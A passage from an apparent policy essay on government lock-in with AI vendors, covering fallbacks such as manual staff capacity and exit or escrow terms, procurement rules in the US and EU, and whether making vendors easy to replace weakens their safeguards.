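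Government projects to build AI models are much smaller than frontier developers' projects, so the performance gap is likely to be large and to grow whenever a company releases a better model. To keep its own model useful as a fallback, the government would have to pay for new training runs indefinitely. The team that builds the model may also become hard to replace, and a ministry could find it just as awkward to discipline its own laboratory as an outside vendor.

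#### Preserved manual capacity

People who can still do the work without AI set a minimum for W. They are especially valuable when every vendor refuses the same demand. The agency has to pay and train them to do work that a model could do more cheaply, and their skills may fade if they only supervise, as may have happened to the Polish doctors.

Few organisations could afford to keep enough staff to do all their work without AI. A benefits office might keep enough to help claimants who are about to lose their homes and let routine letters wait. In 2015 the US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS. A ship's crew can navigate that way for a while without electronics, but an office that now handles ten times as many cases as its staff ever did can't return to its old methods for long.

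#### Exit and escrow terms

A contract can oblige the vendor to export the customer's data in a usable format, help with the move and keep the old service running in the meantime. These terms reduce S. The vendor may charge for them, though they should cost less before the customer signs than during a dispute. In the engine competition, the Air Force secretary was able to require both companies to provide the technical data the government would need to buy spare parts elsewhere, because neither had won yet.

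Bright and colleagues propose a clause giving the government unlimited rights to any model trained on its data, including the weights, but they accept that vendors can keep technology they bring to a contract. For a fine-tuned frontier model, that exception would cover most of what matters, so the government might get only its own training examples and a small set of adjustments that wouldn't work without the vendor's base model.

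Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds the software and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, usually if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops providing support. A vendor that keeps running the service but refuses a new demand wouldn't trigger a release. Frontier developers would also be reluctant to let anyone else store their weights, and a customer that did receive them would still need the hardware and software to run them. A vendor can also dispute the terms in court for longer than the customer can wait.

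### Rules against lock-in, and whether anyone follows them

Bright and colleagues report that in November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to keep "at least two qualified sources for critical program content". The Pentagon already had contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI when it gave Anthropic its ultimatum, but only Claude was running on its classified systems. The other contracts were of little use as a fallback until the products were ready, as with NASA's second crew capsule.

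The department made agreements with several developers in 2026 to put their models on those systems. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals were also calling AI start-ups, including one with 19 employees. The agreements show that the department wanted more choice. To know whether it could now drop another vendor quickly, outsiders would need to see which models are approved for each important task and how long a switch takes in a drill. The department has announced that it finished removing Claude, but it may have moved some tasks from one sole supplier to another.

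In April 2025, the White House budget office told civilian agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, through terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. The memorandum applies to purchases that began from October 2025 and excludes national security systems. A year later, the health department said in a notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which suggests that the memorandum hadn't yet changed how that department planned. The notice doesn't prove a breach, because an agency can have good exit terms and still run out of time to hold a competition.

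The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for an important function must document, test and review a plan for leaving that supplier.

A trial that EU supervisors ran before the law took effect gives some evidence of how well firms have prepared. About 1,000 firms submitted the registers in which they must list their technology contracts, and only 6.5 percent of the registers passed every data check. About half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so many of the errors were probably minor. But a firm with an incomplete list of its suppliers can't have a complete set of exit plans. The trial didn't examine the plans themselves, and a well-written plan could still fail in use. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical to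 the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If most banks plan to move to one of these three clouds, a plan that would work for one bank could fail when hundreds need to move at once.

Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if that isn't technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, it can't charge for switching, though it can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Customers can take their data with them, but the provider can hold back its own intellectual property, which would normally include a model's weights.

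Banning switching fees removes only one part of S. In early 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already stopped charging departing customers to move their data, but Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed cloud provider each year. Some were presumably satisfied, but the figure suggests that fees weren't the only obstacle. The Data Act doesn't cover the cost of retesting or retraining, and it can't improve the substitute. It should most strengthen the threat to leave for customers who have simple systems and already have good alternatives.

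### Does easy replacement weaken safeguards?

A fallback strengthens a customer's bad demands as well as its good ones. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic over the company's two limits because rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms. If every customer could switch that easily, vendors might also compete by offering weaker safeguards.

Suppose the tax agency wants its vendor to remove a safeguard. Without the standby, the vendor can safely refuse as long as the safeguard costs the agency less than $7 million a year. The standby lowers that limit to $3 million. The agency can then get rid of any safeguard that costs it between $3 million and $7 million a year, but it can also enforce any demand for better safeguards that is worth the same amount to it. Whether the standby makes the public safer therefore depends on what the agency is likely to demand.

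Keeping vendors hard to replace is a poor way to protect safeguards. Anthropic's position protected its two limits only until rivals were ready, and the same position would have protected a vendor that wanted to cut its safety testing. A government also has more reason to compel a vendor that is hard to replace. A law requiring every vendor to keep the safeguards would be more dependable, because an agency that wanted one removed would gain nothing by switching vendors. Developers could achieve something similar by all refusing the same request, but competition law may limit agreements between them.

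Such a law is least likely where the government wants the safeguard gone. The objection is strongest there, and a vendor's ability to hold out may be the only protection left for a while. Courts can help only a little, since even the California ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to buy from another vendor.

Vendors compete on what buyers can measure and reward. The Air Force asked for a durable engine, tested its durability and made both companies guarantee it, so they competed to make engines last longer. Camm reports that participants thought the warranties didn't change the designs, but did make the companies reveal how well they expected their engines to perform. An AI buyer could similarly ask each vendor to state how often its model breaks a rule in testing, and to pay if the real rate is higher. This would work for common failures, but rare or hidden ones might not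 appear before the next contract, and a vendor could save money by neglecting them, much as New York garages with more competitors passed more cars.

Fallbacks also differ in which demands they support. An agency with an open-weight model can retrain it to remove safeguards, so this fallback suits an overseer that wants fewer limits. Manual capacity lets a hospital suspend every available model until the developers fix a dangerous fault, but it would hardly help a government that wanted AI to watch millions of people, because the government could never hire enough staff to replace it.
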